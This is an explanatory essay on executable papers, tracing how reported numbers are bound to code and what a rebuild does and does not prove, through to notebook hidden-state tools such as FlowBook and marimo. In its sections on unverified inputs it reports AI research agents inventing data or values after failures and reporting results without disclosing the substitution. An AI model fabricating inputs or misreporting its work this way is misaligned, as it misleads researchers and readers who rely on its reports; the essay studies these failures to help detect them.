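# Executable papers: binding reported numbers to the code that produces them

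## What an executable paper is

An executable paper is a research document in which code produces the figures, tables and numbers in the text when someone builds the document. The author keeps a source file containing prose and either code or pointers to code, and software turns that file into the finished pages. Anyone with the source file, the data and suitable software can rebuild the paper by running the code again, and check whether the results match.

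Statisticians have written executable papers for more than twenty years. The technique is now also used with research agents, which are AI systems that plan and run experiments and write up the results with little human help. An agent can fill a paper with numbers much faster than a human reader can trace them, so it matters whether software can trace them instead. Software can do this only if the paper has bindings. A binding is a recorded link that software can follow from a printed number, table or figure to the code or result file it came from.

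### How numbers usually reach a paper

Most papers have no such links. Leisch (2002), in *Sweave, Part I*, described the traditional way of writing up an analysis as two separate steps, in which the analyst first works through the data and then writes a report around the results. Analysts usually copy the numbers into the report from a program's output. This practice has continued. *Why reproducible manuscripts?*, the Center for Open Science's account of writing up a large project on the reproducibility of social and behavioural research, reports that reproducibility tends to stop with the code, and authors then paste the results into the manuscript by hand.

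Suppose a team tries two methods, A and B, on the same test. A scores 81.2% and B scores 77.4%, so the author types that A leads by 3.8 points. A week later a colleague finds a mistake in the data, and correcting it lowers A's score to 80.6%. The author reruns the analysis and replaces the table of scores, but the sentence three pages later still gives the lead as 3.8 points, when it is now 3.2.

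A careful reader could catch this error by subtracting. But papers often print only a derived figure, such as a ratio or an average over many runs, without the numbers needed to check it.

An inline expression removes the copying. It is a piece of code that the author places in a sentence where a number would stand, and the build replaces it with its value. Here is the same sentence written both ways, in the notation of a current publishing tool called Quarto:

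| | Line in the source file | Built line, before the correction | Built line, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed number | Method A leads by 3.8 points. | Method A leads by 3.8 points. | Method A leads by 3.8 points. |
| Inline expression | Method A leads by `` `{python} gap` `` points. | Method A leads by 3.8 points. | Method A leads by 3.2 points. |

The value of `gap` comes from a few lines of code earlier in the same source file:

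```python
import json
scores = json.load(open("scores.json"))
gap = round(scores["A"] - scores["B"], 1)
```

The file `scores.json` is a result file, meaning the experiment's own code wrote the measured values to it. The paper's code block reads the two scores, subtracts, and rounds to one decimal place. Without the rounding, Python would print the gap as 3.1999999999999886, because it stores decimal fractions as binary approximations. Quarto's *Inline Code* page recommends doing the work in an ordinary code block like this and putting only a simple, finished value in the sentence.

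Authors still type the words around the number. If the correction had lowered A to 77.0%, the built sentence would have read that A "leads by -0.4 points". Authors can let code choose the words too, and the Center for Open Science suggests writing several versions of a conclusion in advance, one for each possible outcome. That takes much more foresight than binding a number.

### From source file to finished page

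The small example in Leisch's article is still a good illustration of a build, because the article prints the source file and the finished page one after the other. The example uses R, a programming language for statistics, and LaTeX, a typesetting language many scientists use to write papers. Its data are the body and heart weights of cats.

First the software parses the document, separating the code from the prose. In this format, a line that begins with `<<...>>=` starts a block of code, and a line that begins with `@` returns to prose. The cats file has four blocks of code and three inline expressions in the prose.

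Next, R runs the blocks in the order they appear. The first block loads the data and two software packages, and a setting hides this block from the reader. The second fits a regression and shows both the command and its output. The third turns the regression's coefficients into a table, and the fourth draws a scatter plot. The order matters because the third block uses an object that the second created.

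The software then inserts the values into the text. The source has `\Sexpr{nrow(cats)}` in place of the number of cats. This expression counts the rows of the data table, and the software replaces it with the result, 144. It replaces two more expressions with the numbers of female cats (47) and male cats (97). The result is an ordinary LaTeX file with the numbers, the table and the figure in place. Finally, LaTeX typesets that file to produce the finished page.

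The 144 is already plain text when LaTeX starts, so a reader who has only the PDF cannot tell it from a 144 that somebody typed. That reader cannot use the binding either, because it exists only in the source file. *Example Quarto manuscript* (2022), a demonstration with simulated clinical data, sets every computed value in bold so that readers can recognize it. It reports 99 subjects, then 159 after a second batch of 60, then 209 after a third batch of 50, and the totals and group sizes update without retyping.

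The prose in the cats example mistakenly describes the model as a regression of heart weight "by sex and gender", while the code directly below fits heart weight to body weight and sex. The build succeeded despite the mistake because nothing links an English description to a formula in R.

### Where the formats came from

The oldest ancestor of the executable paper is literate programming. In *Literate Programming* (1984), the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed that programmers write chiefly to explain to other people what they want a computer to do. His system, WEB, kept a program and its explanation in one source file. A tool called WEAVE turned that file into a typeset document describing the program, and a tool called TANGLE turned it into a version that a computer could execute. Because both came from the same source, the explanation and the program stayed consistent. WEAVE did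 not run the program, however, so the document contained no computed values. Later formats took the single source file from Knuth.

Sweave, the system in the cats example, added the step of running the code. Leisch built it so that a report would update automatically whenever the data or the analysis changed, and from the start its inline expressions put computed values into sentences. A companion command, Stangle, extracts all the code into a separate file, as Knuth's second tool did.

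The R package knitr followed in 2012. Xie's *knitr package* presents it as an alternative to Sweave with a more flexible design, finer control of graphics, and caching, which stores results so that the next build can reuse them. It also works with formats other than LaTeX, and most users met it through R Markdown, which uses Markdown, a much simpler plain-text notation, for the prose. The knitr reference card shows the same value written as `\Sexpr{z}` in a LaTeX document and as `` `r z` `` in an R Markdown document.

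According to the tutorial *knitr in a knutshell*, R Markdown's users are now moving to its successor, Quarto, the tool in the worked example. R for Data Science's *Quarto* chapter describes it as a command-line tool that unifies the functions of many R Markdown packages. Because Quarto runs outside R, the same inline notation works for Python, Julia, R and Observable (a form of JavaScript). Quarto does not generally evaluate inline expressions in a document's title or in the settings that hold figure captions. Captions have a workaround, but a number in a title is normally typed by hand.

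Jupyter notebooks come from a different tradition, interactive computing, and are the format readers most often misunderstand. A computational notebook is a document of text cells and code cells, with the output of each code cell saved below it. The author runs cells one at a time and sees each result immediately. Rule, Birmingham and colleagues (2018) report in *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Research in Jupyter Notebooks* that the code-hosting site GitHub held more than 2.8 million Jupyter notebooks by September 2018, some of them records of academic research.

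A plain Jupyter notebook does not bind the numbers in its text to the code that computes them. A code cell can print 3.2 while the text cell above it still has a hand-typed 3.8. The saved output may also depend on hidden state, meaning values that earlier actions left in memory or on disk and that the visible code no longer shows. Rule and colleagues advise authors to restart the notebook regularly and rerun every cell, and they warn that using a notebook does not by itself guarantee reproducibility.

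Extensions can make it possible to run code inside a notebook's text. *Example Quarto manuscript* lists Jupyter Book among the tools that do this. Quarto can also evaluate inline expressions in a notebook, but only when Quarto itself executes the notebook. In the JupyterLab editor, the author sees the raw expression instead of its value.

### LaTeX papers that read their numbers from a file

Many researchers write in LaTeX and don't want to move their analysis into the manuscript. They can get most of the same effect with generated macros. A macro is a short name that stands for a piece of text. The analysis script ends by writing a file of macros, with lines such as `\newcommand{\gap}{3.2}`. The manuscript loads that file, and the author writes "Method A leads by `\gap{}` points" in the source. When the data change, the author reruns the script and recompiles the paper.

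*The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024) uses a Python script to draw its figures and write some of its numerical results into macro files, which LaTeX reads at every compilation. The paper reports that this made writing easier because each correction is made only once, in the script. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (Bennett, 2025) makes the practice part of a physics group's working rules, under which the output of an analysis workflow should include generated definitions as well as plots and tables. Research agents also do this. In a log from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, one agent keeps its paper's values in a file called `numbers.tex` and compares macros with the logs of a rerun.

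A macro file links numbers to code more loosely than an inline expression does, because compiling the paper does not run the analysis. LaTeX accepts an outdated or hand-edited file as readily as a fresh one. *Reproducible Science with LaTeX* (Bar and Wang, 2020) closes this gap by having the LaTeX document run the outside programs during compilation and include their output. It gives worked examples in R, Julia and MATLAB.

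*Rxiv-Maker* (2025) also runs scripts at build time, but from a Markdown manuscript that it converts to LaTeX. Its own paper fetches the latest public data on submissions to the preprint server arXiv, counts them, and inserts the total, 3.1 million, into a sentence. Rebuilding the paper a year later will produce a larger total. This suits a running count, but it would make a particular published figure harder to confirm. It also gives the build an external dependency, which is anything a rebuild needs from outside the document.

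Large writing teams have a further problem, which is that most co-authors will not work in a code editor. Center for Open Science ran into it and settled on placeholders. The co-authors wrote in Google Docs and typed a tag such as `{n_journals}` where a number belonged, and code filled the tags in. The first version needed at least three manual steps. The second converted the document to a Word file and replaced all the tags in a single run, at the price of some minor formatting trouble. The team had been almost certain that its data covered 62 journals. Writing the tag instead of "62" still seemed worth the bother, because the habit left fewer errors and exposed a few places where the team's assumptions were wrong. (The same account names the journal eLife's Executable Research Article as a comparable tool.)

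In each format the gap from the worked example would look like this in the author's source:

| Format | What stands in the sentence | What puts the value there |
|---|---|---|
| Sweave, or knitr with LaTeX | `\Sexpr{gap}` | R, during the build |
| R Markdown | `` `r gap` `` | R, during the build |
| Quarto | `` `{python} gap` `` | Python, when Quarto executes the document |
| Plain Jupyter notebook | 3.2 | The author's typing |
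| LaTeX with generated macros | `\gap{}` | LaTeX, from a file that a script wrote earlier |
| Placeholder in a word processor | `{gap}` | A script that fills in the tags |

### Sharing code, rerunning it, and building the paper from it

People use the word "reproducible" for three different practices, and a paper can have one of them without the others.

Sharing code means that authors deposit their scripts, and sometimes their data, alongside the paper. In the worked example, the deposit could contain everything needed to compute 3.2 while the paper still reported 3.8. Sharing lets readers check the reported number, but it doesn't check the number automatically.

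Rerunning means executing the code and comparing its output with the results the paper reports. This is close to the definition of "reproducible" that Bennett adopts, in which another researcher performs the same analysis on the same data and obtains the same results. The comparison can be tedious, because the person rerunning the code must match each number in the PDF to a line of output before any disagreement can show. The Center for Open Science says the manual pasting step is one of the things that make this matching hard for outsiders.

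Software can take over the comparison. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) comes with scripts that recompute its results on a laptop from three public datasets. The last script, `audit.py`, rederives every numerical claim, reports a pass or a fail for each, and checks that the typeset PDF contains exactly those numbers. Such a script would have flagged the 3.8 if its author had included that sentence in the checks and someone had run it after the correction.

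When a paper is built from its code, nobody has to compare a bound number with the program's output, because the printed value is that output. Numbers the author typed can still be wrong. If a document has two hundred inline expressions and one typed figure in the abstract, the build will typeset the typed figure with the rest. A team can also build its paper on a private machine and publish only the PDF. This protects the team from copying errors but gives readers nothing more to check.

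## What a successful rebuild proves, and what it leaves open

A build that finishes without an error shows only that the code ran. To learn more, somebody has to compare the new pages with the published ones. If a number comes out the same, one line of notation is enough to say what the match establishes:

p = r(f(x, e))

Here p is the printed number, x is the input, and f is the code. The environment e covers the software packages and their versions, the machine, and settings such as the random seed. The last step, r, is the rounding and formatting that turn the computed value into printed text. In the example of methods A and B, x is the file `scores.json`, f subtracts one score from the other, and r rounds 3.1999999999999886 to 3.2. A matching rebuild shows that this code, run on this input in this environment, produces this printed number.

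A successful rebuild shows that one combination of code, data and settings produces the reported number, but other combinations can be just as reproducible. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (Youssef, 2026) tests software that looks for attacks in network traffic. One method scored 0.514, 0.427 and 0.359 on the same records under three random seeds. A rebuild that keeps the first seed should return 0.514 without revealing the other two scores. Another method, ECOD, scored 0.758 on a set of records alone and 0.755 on the same records when Youssef processed them with 240,000 others, because the library uses the whole batch in its calculation. Both figures reproduce exactly, so a matching rebuild can't establish either one as "the" ECOD score on that data.

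Rounding also makes a match weaker evidence. Any value between 3.15 and 3.25 prints as 3.2, so a small fault in the code or data may not change the printed number.

### From the world to the sentence

The formula covers only the steps from a file to a string of digits. A scientific claim also includes the earlier event in the world and the later sentence describing what the number is. The table covers this whole chain, again with methods A and B.

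| Link | A possible fault | Does a matching rebuild test the link? |
|---|---|---|
| World to input file | Someone marked the correct answers wrongly | No |
| Input file to computation | The code loads a different file from the one the paper names | No, if it loads the same wrong file again |
| Computation to result file | Someone edited a score in `scores.json` by hand | Yes, if the rebuild runs the experiment again |
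| Result file to printed number | The sentence still gives an old gap of 3.8 | Yes |
| Printed number to sentence | The 3.2 comes from practice questions, and the sentence says test questions | No |

A successful rebuild shows that the code produces the reported result, but not that the code is right. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, lists generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm among the known failures. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins without weighting for how much of each map cell is land. No error appeared, and the finished figure was within a few per cent of the reference values, close enough to look right. Rerunning the script would draw the same wrong figure.

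Youssef's own paper had a similar history. Its first two public versions described the detector's score as the probability that the traffic had changed at exactly that record. The released code instead returned the larger of an outlier measure and a quarter of the probability of a recent change. A rebuild of those versions would have found no discrepancy, because it would have compared the code's output with numbers produced by the same code. An adversarial review and a line-by-line audit were needed to find the mismatch.

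The same versions also show how the last link breaks. They reported a "latency in milliseconds", but the program never read a clock. It counted the records between the start of an attack and the first alert, and the papers reported that count with the wrong unit. In AI-written papers, misattributing real numbers may be a more common problem than inventing them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in its sample were misattributed rather than missing from the agents' files.

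An input file can also be wrong without any misconduct. Youssef used a corrected release of a popular traffic dataset because the original had faulty labels, and notes that in earlier work, correcting the labels changed how well detectors appeared to perform. Papers that relied on the old labels could still have rebuilt perfectly.

### How deep the rebuild goes

What a rebuild proves depends on where it starts. Suppose A and B are two trained image classifiers. Regenerating the sentence from `scores.json` takes about a second and would catch a mistyped 3.8 but little else. If the authors also saved each classifier's answer to every test image, a rebuild can recompute the 80.6 and the 77.4 from those answers, which would also catch an edited score. Starting from the training images means training both models again. That may take days on expensive hardware, and the new models will often score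 slightly differently, so the person comparing the results has to decide how large a difference to accept. Authors can truthfully say that the paper "rebuilds from code" in all three cases.

A long analysis can be written as two functions run in sequence. The experiment h turns the raw input into a result file, y = h(x, e), and the paper's code g turns that file into a number, p = r(g(y, e)). A shallow rebuild runs only g and takes y as given, so it carries anything false in y into the paper. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents try to reproduce physics papers, found several tasks where an agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow performance, and then produced output files in the required format with invented values, which a shallow rebuild would not detect.

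If a build tool caches results, a rebuild may also unintentionally skip some of the computation and reuse a stored value that the current code would no longer produce.

One paper can mix several depths. Youssef generated most of the numbers afresh, but re-derived the results of one experiment, on how common attacks are, from archived runs that predate the audit. Other analyses start from the archived score of each record. Recomputing one headline figure this way gave 0.728355, while the original run had given 0.728337. The paper states the difference of 0.000018. It changes nothing, but it would have failed a strict equality test. The archive lacked individual scores for some datasets, so those results have no error intervals.

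Even the deepest rebuild starts from a file that somebody made. Youssef's main data file holds 1.6 million of about 2.09 million eligible records, chosen by a fixed quota for each day. The quotas alone lowered the share of attacks from 24.2% to 22.1%. A rebuild that starts from this file does not repeat that selection.

### When the code makes up its own input

An unverified input is data or a stored value that the code accepts without any check of where it came from. Suppose the scores from five runs of each method are on a server, and a research agent writes this block to fetch them:

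```python
import json, random
from urllib.request import urlopen

try:
    runs = json.load(urlopen(DATA_URL))
except OSError:
    random.seed(0)
    runs = {m: [random.uniform(70, 90) for _ in range(5)]
            for m in ("A", "B")}

gap = round(sum(runs["A"]) / 5 - sum(runs["B"]) / 5, 1)
```

The lines after `except` run only if the download fails. Programmers write such branches to test the rest of a script offline. Here the address has a typo, so the download fails every time. The branch then draws ten random numbers between 70 and 90 and gives five to each method. A averages 81.2, B averages 80.2, and the paper reports, "Method A leads by 1.0 points."

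Nothing in the build fails. A colleague who runs all the code in order on a different computer, starting from an empty memory, also gets 1.0, because `random.seed(0)` starts the random number generator from the same place each time. The formula still holds exactly, but x is now the number 0 and has nothing to do with either method. Fixing the seed is normally good practice, but here it removes the one symptom that might have revealed the fault, which is that the gap would otherwise change with every build.

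If someone later corrects the address, the next rebuild will give a different gap and expose the substitution, unless the script reuses saved data. Scripts often save what they load to avoid downloading it twice. If the script checks for a saved file first and that file contains the ten random numbers, the paper will still show 1.0, whatever the server returns.

Real agents have done nearly this. In *GenoMAS* (2025), a system of AI agents that analyse genetic data, one agent could not read the patient information in a dataset on atherosclerosis. It set the seed to 123, labelled a random 40% of the samples as cases, and drew ages between 40 and 80. Any association with the disease in the resulting table was noise, but the table passed the system's check on the distribution of labels, and the system saved it as usable. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent lost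 access to a high-resolution configuration of a model and substituted an alternative. The agent logged the change correctly, but the substitution changed the set of simulations it was analysing, and therefore what the result meant.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) deliberately set this trap by giving models an empty data file. Across all three versions of the task, every model generated synthetic data and delivered a substantial report. In one case, the file had nine column headings and no rows, and the model reported loading 2,400 rows without disclosing that it had made them up. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that an earlier system, Agent Laboratory, created a synthetic dataset in one run and used only part of the supplied data in another, and that the final paper sometimes didn't mention it. These staged tests and selected incidents don't show how often substitution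 happens in ordinary work, but they do show that it can happen without intent to deceive or an unusual bug.

Deleting the `except` branch fixes the example, because an error then stops the build. *GenoMAS* proposes much the same rule for its agents, which must mark the data as unavailable rather than use synthetic labels.

### A published result that matched its false data

Inputs can be false even without a software fault. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign a promise of truthfulness at the top rather than the bottom. One of their three studies was a field experiment with 13,488 of a car insurer's customers, who reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom.

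The data became public in 2020, when *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported that new experiments had failed to replicate the effect. All five original authors co-wrote that paper. In the posted file, the average is 26,098.40 miles for signing at the top and 23,670.64 for signing at the bottom, a difference of 2,428 miles when rounded. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024), a statistical re-examination of the case, confirms that the original manuscript gives this figure and finds that the columns calculated from the raw odometer readings were correct. If the 2012 article had been an executable paper, this result would have rebuilt.

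In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. A team of anonymous researchers had found most of it. The miles driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 and stopped abruptly there, so about as many customers had driven 500 miles as 40,000. People tend to round large numbers when they write them down, and many of the earlier odometer readings were round thousands, but the readings from the experiment had no more round thousands than chance would produce. Exactly half of the earlier readings for the first car (6,744) were in the font Calibri and the other half in Cambria, and the Cambria readings looked like copies of the Calibri ones with up to 1,000 miles added. The journal retracted the article that September, in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021).

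None of these clues concerns the arithmetic. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* divides this kind of investigation into checking the raw data, the file derived from them, and the analysis. It makes some minor criticisms of the analysis and none of the derived file. The serious problems were all in the raw data, where rerunning the calculation couldn't reveal them.

### What a file hash fixes

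Authors can record a hash of every input file, which is a short string computed from the file's bytes. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Youssef stores the SHA-256 hash of the inputs with every run, along with the code version, the seed and a hash of the environment.

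A hash identifies the exact bytes that went into the computation, so if someone swaps or edits the data later, the hashes will no longer match. But a matching hash doesn't show that the data are true. The ten random numbers in the worked example have a valid hash once the script has saved them, and so does the spreadsheet of odometer readings.

A hash is stronger evidence when it comes from someone other than the author. The insurer, The Hartford, told Fountain (2023), in *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*, that it had supplied data on about 3,700 policies, while the research article had more than 13,000. It said someone had altered the data and added fabricated entries. Dan Ariely, the author who dealt with the company, said he got the file from the insurer and had no further involvement with the data. Data Colada says the spreadsheet cannot show who fabricated it. If the insurer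 had published a hash when it sent its file, anyone could have checked whether a file presented as the original was the one it sent. The authors would have had to keep an unchanged copy, because even innocent cleaning changes the hash. A matching hash would only have shown that the file was the insurer's, not whether the customers had told the truth about their cars.

### Who runs the build

An author who controls the code, the inputs and the outputs can satisfy every rule of an executable paper with one line:

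```python
gap = 3.2
```

A sentence can have an inline expression that software can trace from the printed number to the code, even when the code is just a typed-in constant. In the formula, this means f ignores x. A less obvious version is to type the two scores into `scores.json` and have the code subtract them. So far, this is more a logical possibility than an observed habit. In the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined, the checks for hard-coded values almost never flagged anything.

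An outsider who reruns the author's files can confirm that nobody edited the PDF afterwards and that the result doesn't depend on one laptop. This check would not detect either version of the typed-in number. If the outsider instead fetched the data from its original source and reran the experiment, computed scores would replace the hand-typed ones and reveal the mismatch. Even then, the line `gap = 3.2` would go unnoticed until somebody read it.

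An easy way to check whether a number comes from the data file, without reading the code, is to change the file. If halving every score leaves the gap at 3.2, the number doesn't come from the file. The same test exposes the random substitute. An ordinary rebuild can't detect either problem, because it keeps the input the same.

The problem of control is worse with a research agent than with a human team, because one system often writes the code, fetches the data, produces the result files and runs the build, and it may also write the checks.

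Youssef is unusually frank about how little such checks can cover. In Youssef's paper, each measured value is a macro that a script generates from a run's records, and the build fails if a number that looks like a measurement has no such record. It also fails if two runs produce different values for the same macro, or if a derived figure disagrees with the values printed beside it. An appendix lists what the checks don't cover: the prose, constants that define the experiment, values quoted from other papers, and above all whether the code, labels, preprocessing or interpretation are correct. According to Youssef, the checks establish that a number "came from a recorded execution on recorded inputs, and nothing beyond that."

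The appendix also describes a check that went wrong. It reported that every number in the manuscript traced to a recorded run, but the only file it had read was one it had generated from those records. Every number in that file was bound to pass, and the check would have missed a number typed by hand into the manuscript. Another check reported no undefined references in a document whose citations pointed to nothing. Youssef advises asking which files any such check actually reads. That seems right, but an outsider can find out only if the author publishes the checking script as well as its result.

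### The reply that a bound false number is open to inspection

Defenders of executable papers can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a false number is easier to catch when it is bound to its code. A sceptical reader can't trace a 3.2 that was typed into a word processor, but if the number is bound and the files are public, the reader can follow it to `gap = 3.2` or `random.seed(0)` and see the problem. The *GenoMAS* agent left a note saying that it had generated synthetic data for testing, so a person reading the log would have found the substitution. Data Colada makes the same argument about the insurance study, whose fabrication came to light because the data were posted, and asks journals to require data posting.

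This is a good reply, but exposure works only when the author publishes the files and somebody competent looks at them. The insurance study appeared in 2012, and its data came out eight years later. The people who posted the data had noticed that the two groups differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, and they suggested that the random assignment might have failed. Other readers worked out what had happened by looking at the distribution of single values and the fonts in the spreadsheet.

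That kind of attention is scarce. Kong and colleagues mention one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses without a colleague looking at any of them. Binding makes those mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to open the files.

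## Tests of notebook software: results that depend on hidden state

Opening the files doesn't always settle the matter, because a saved notebook can contain sound code, sound data and an output that the two together don't produce. Here are three cells of a notebook:

```python
# Cell 1
from statistics import mean
x = [4, 6, 8, 30]

# Cell 2: drop the last reading, which is faulty
del x[-1]

# Cell 3
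print(mean(x))
```

In a clean run, which executes all the code in order from an empty memory, cell 2 removes the 30 and cell 3 prints 6. If the author runs cell 2 twice, perhaps because nothing appeared the first time, the second run also removes the 8, and cell 3 prints 5. The author then saves the notebook and copies the 5 into a paper. The shortened list is hidden state, because the code in the file is the same as after a clean run and anyone who reads it will expect 6.

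Jupyter leaves one clue, a number beside each code cell that shows when the cell last ran. A clean run numbers these cells 1, 2 and 3, but the faulty notebook has 1, 3 and 4. The file doesn't record what ran second. The author may have run cell 2 twice, run cell 3 early to look at the mean, or deleted a scratch cell. Only the first of these changes the answer. Macke, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions*, note that a saved notebook keeps only the latest number for each cell, so a reader can't reconstruct the session from it. Irregular numbering is also common. Siddik, Li and Bezemer (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*, cite a finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub had not been run in linear order.

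A notebook saved after its cells were run by hand can contain results that depend on hidden state. Building the document by running every block in order from an empty memory prevents this.

### Deleted cells, old functions, crashes and files

Deleting a cell, like running one twice, can create hidden state. If the author in the example runs everything once and then deletes cell 2, the notebook still shows a mean of 6, although the remaining code would print 12. *Plainbook* (de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion as its standard example, since variables remain after the cell that created them is deleted.

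Running cells out of order can be harder to spot. Macke and colleagues describe an analyst who writes a function in the first cell, stores it in a dictionary in the second, and applies the dictionary's functions to two tables in the third. The analyst then fixes a bug in the function and reruns the first and third cells, but not the second. The dictionary still holds the old function, so the results don't change, and the analyst may conclude that the fix made no difference. Macke and colleagues call a value stale if anything it was computed from has since changed or is itself stale. The dictionary is stale here because the function changed after the dictionary was built.

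A cell that crashes partway through can also leave behind changes made by the lines that ran before the error. *CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell that updates a neural network's parameters and then fails on a later line, where it tests the network. When the author fixes that line and reruns the cell, it updates the parameters a second time, but the finished notebook shows only one update.

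Hidden state in files is a worse problem than hidden state in memory because it survives a restart, as the saved random numbers did in the previous section. The same can happen with real data. If cell 1 reuses readings it saved to disk earlier, the author can correct an error in the collection code, restart the notebook, and still get the old mean. A clean run on another computer would expose the problem unless the author had sent the saved readings with the notebook.

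### An exact definition of a consistent notebook

*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) defines a trustworthy notebook in a way that software can enforce. It treats a notebook as a list of cells with code C₁ to Cₙ and recorded outputs O₁ to Oₙ, plus a shared store, the memory that maps names to values. The notebook is output consistent if and only if some top-to-bottom execution of all its cells, starting from an empty store, gives exactly the outputs O₁ to Oₙ. The example is output consistent when it shows 6 but not when it shows 5.

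The word "some" allows for randomness. If a cell simulates one roll of a die, there are six possible top-to-bottom executions, and the recorded output only has to match one of them. An output-consistent notebook can therefore print a different number the next time someone runs it. The definition covers only outputs, not numbers typed into text cells.

Checking the definition directly would mean rerunning the whole notebook after every edit, which can take hours. FlowBook, a plugin for Jupyter, instead enforces a stricter property that it can check one cell at a time. It records the set of locations that each cell reads, Rᵢ, and the set that it writes, Wᵢ. A location is a variable or a single column of a data table. FlowBook then applies four rules to each cell i:

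| Rule | In symbols | An action that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The cell doesn't read and write the same location | Rᵢ ∩ Wᵢ = ∅ | Deleting the last item of `x` in place |
| Cells above wrote everything the cell reads | Rᵢ ⊆ W₁ ∪ … ∪ Wᵢ₋₁ | Using a table before running the cell that loads it |
| No cell below writes anything the cell reads | Rᵢ ∩ (Wᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ) = ∅ | Going back up to plot a column that a later cell created |
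| The cell writes nothing that cells above read | Wᵢ ∩ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rᵢ₋₁) = ∅ | Overwriting readings that an earlier cell has averaged |

Freund and colleagues call a notebook that obeys these rules rerun consistent, because any cell can then run again, at any time, and give the same output. (Rᵢ counts only values that come from outside the cell. A cell that sets `x` to 0 and then adds 1 to it reads nothing.)

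FlowBook copies the notebook's memory before a cell runs, tracks what the cell reads, and then compares memory with the copy to find what the cell changed. If the cell breaks a rule, FlowBook restores the copy and reports the problem. In the worked example, it would reject cell 2 the first time the author ran it, and the list would go back to four values. The author could then write `y = x[:-1]` and print the mean of `y`, which would be 6 no matter how many times cell 2 ran.

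FlowBook marks a cell as stale when a change elsewhere makes its output out of date, even if the change breaks no rule. Freund and colleagues give the example of a scientist who plots air-quality readings and then adds a cell that multiplies them by a calibration factor of 1.8. In ordinary Jupyter, the old plot stays with no warning. When the scientist later changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the cell, it multiplies the already calibrated readings again, for a total factor of 3.33, and the plot rises well into the range marked unhealthy. Rerunning the plot doesn't correct the error. FlowBook makes the scientist put the calibrated readings in a new column, and marks the plot as stale whenever the factor changes.

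Freund and colleagues prove that if no cell is stale, the notebook is output consistent, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof relies on FlowBook detecting every read and write. To be safe, FlowBook counts reading a variable as reading everything reachable from it, and it doesn't let later cells read objects that it can't copy, such as open file handles. It also tracks the files that a notebook opens and can undo changes to them. But it assumes that any file the notebook reads existed before the first cell ran, so it doesn't protect against the false inputs described in the previous section. The guarantee also excludes cells that authors exempt by marking them as diagnostic.

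### FlowBook on 61 notebooks

To evaluate FlowBook, Freund and colleagues took popular public notebooks from six monthly competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. They kept 61 that used public data, ran without error and finished within an hour. FlowBook flagged 203 of the 999 code cells in these notebooks, and 48 of the notebooks had at least one flagged cell.

The researchers then tested whether each flagged cell could alter results. After running the whole notebook from top to bottom, they reran either the flagged cell and everything below it or an earlier cell whose data the flagged cell had overwritten. Some visible output changed for 126 of the 203 cells (62%). Another 43 changed only values in memory, 23 wrote back the same values as before, and 11 were false alarms.

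Freund and colleagues conclude that output inconsistency "is common in practice". I think the experiment supports only the weaker claim that the opportunity for it is common.

Every notebook in the sample had just run cleanly from top to bottom, so its outputs were consistent until the researchers reran something. The sample excluded notebooks that fail on a clean run, including those that depend on a cell their author has deleted.

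The faults were easy to repair. Freund and colleagues gave an AI coding agent the rules and some examples, and it fixed all 203 cells with local edits, at a median of 14 seconds per attempt. A second agent reviewed the repairs, the repaired notebooks were rerun to compare their outputs with the originals, and the researchers read every change. Seven of the 48 notebooks needed a second round, six of them because the outputs had changed.

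The checks add a median of 26 milliseconds each time a cell runs, and less than a second in 99% of cases. The delay grows with the amount of data in memory. About half of the reruns delayed by more than a second came from one notebook with a 4.3-gigabyte matrix. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the rules tolerable over a day's work, and some of the rules will annoy them. For example, FlowBook rejects a cell that corrects a single entry in a table, and requires the author to assign the whole column.

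### Restarting, reacting, and running in a line

The simplest remedy for hidden state is to restart the notebook and run all of it, as Rule and colleagues recommend. The worked example then prints 6 again. Rerunning is slow if a cell trains a model, and an ordinary restart doesn't delete files. A rerun also may not restore the author's state. Li, Chockchowwat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kishu* that it may produce a different random split of the data. Their tool saves what each cell changes, so an author can return to an earlier state without recomputing it.

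Reactive notebooks, such as marimo for Python, Pluto for Julia and Observable for JavaScript, rerun only the cells that depend on a change, much as a spreadsheet does. marimo reads each cell's code without running it, lists the global names that the cell defines and uses, and links the cells into a graph. When the user runs a cell, marimo either reruns the cells that depend on it or marks them as stale, whichever the user has chosen. Deleting a cell also deletes its variables. Cells run in the order set by the graph, not their order on the page, so a helper function can sit at the bottom.

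marimo's developers promise that it "guarantees your code, outputs, and program state are consistent". The guide to marimo contains an important exception, which is that the software doesn't track changes made inside an existing object. The worked example falls squarely within it. If cell 2 said `x = x[:-1]`, marimo would refuse to run the notebook, because two cells would define `x`. But `del x[-1]` defines nothing. It alters a list that already exists, so the graph has no link from cell 2 to the mean.

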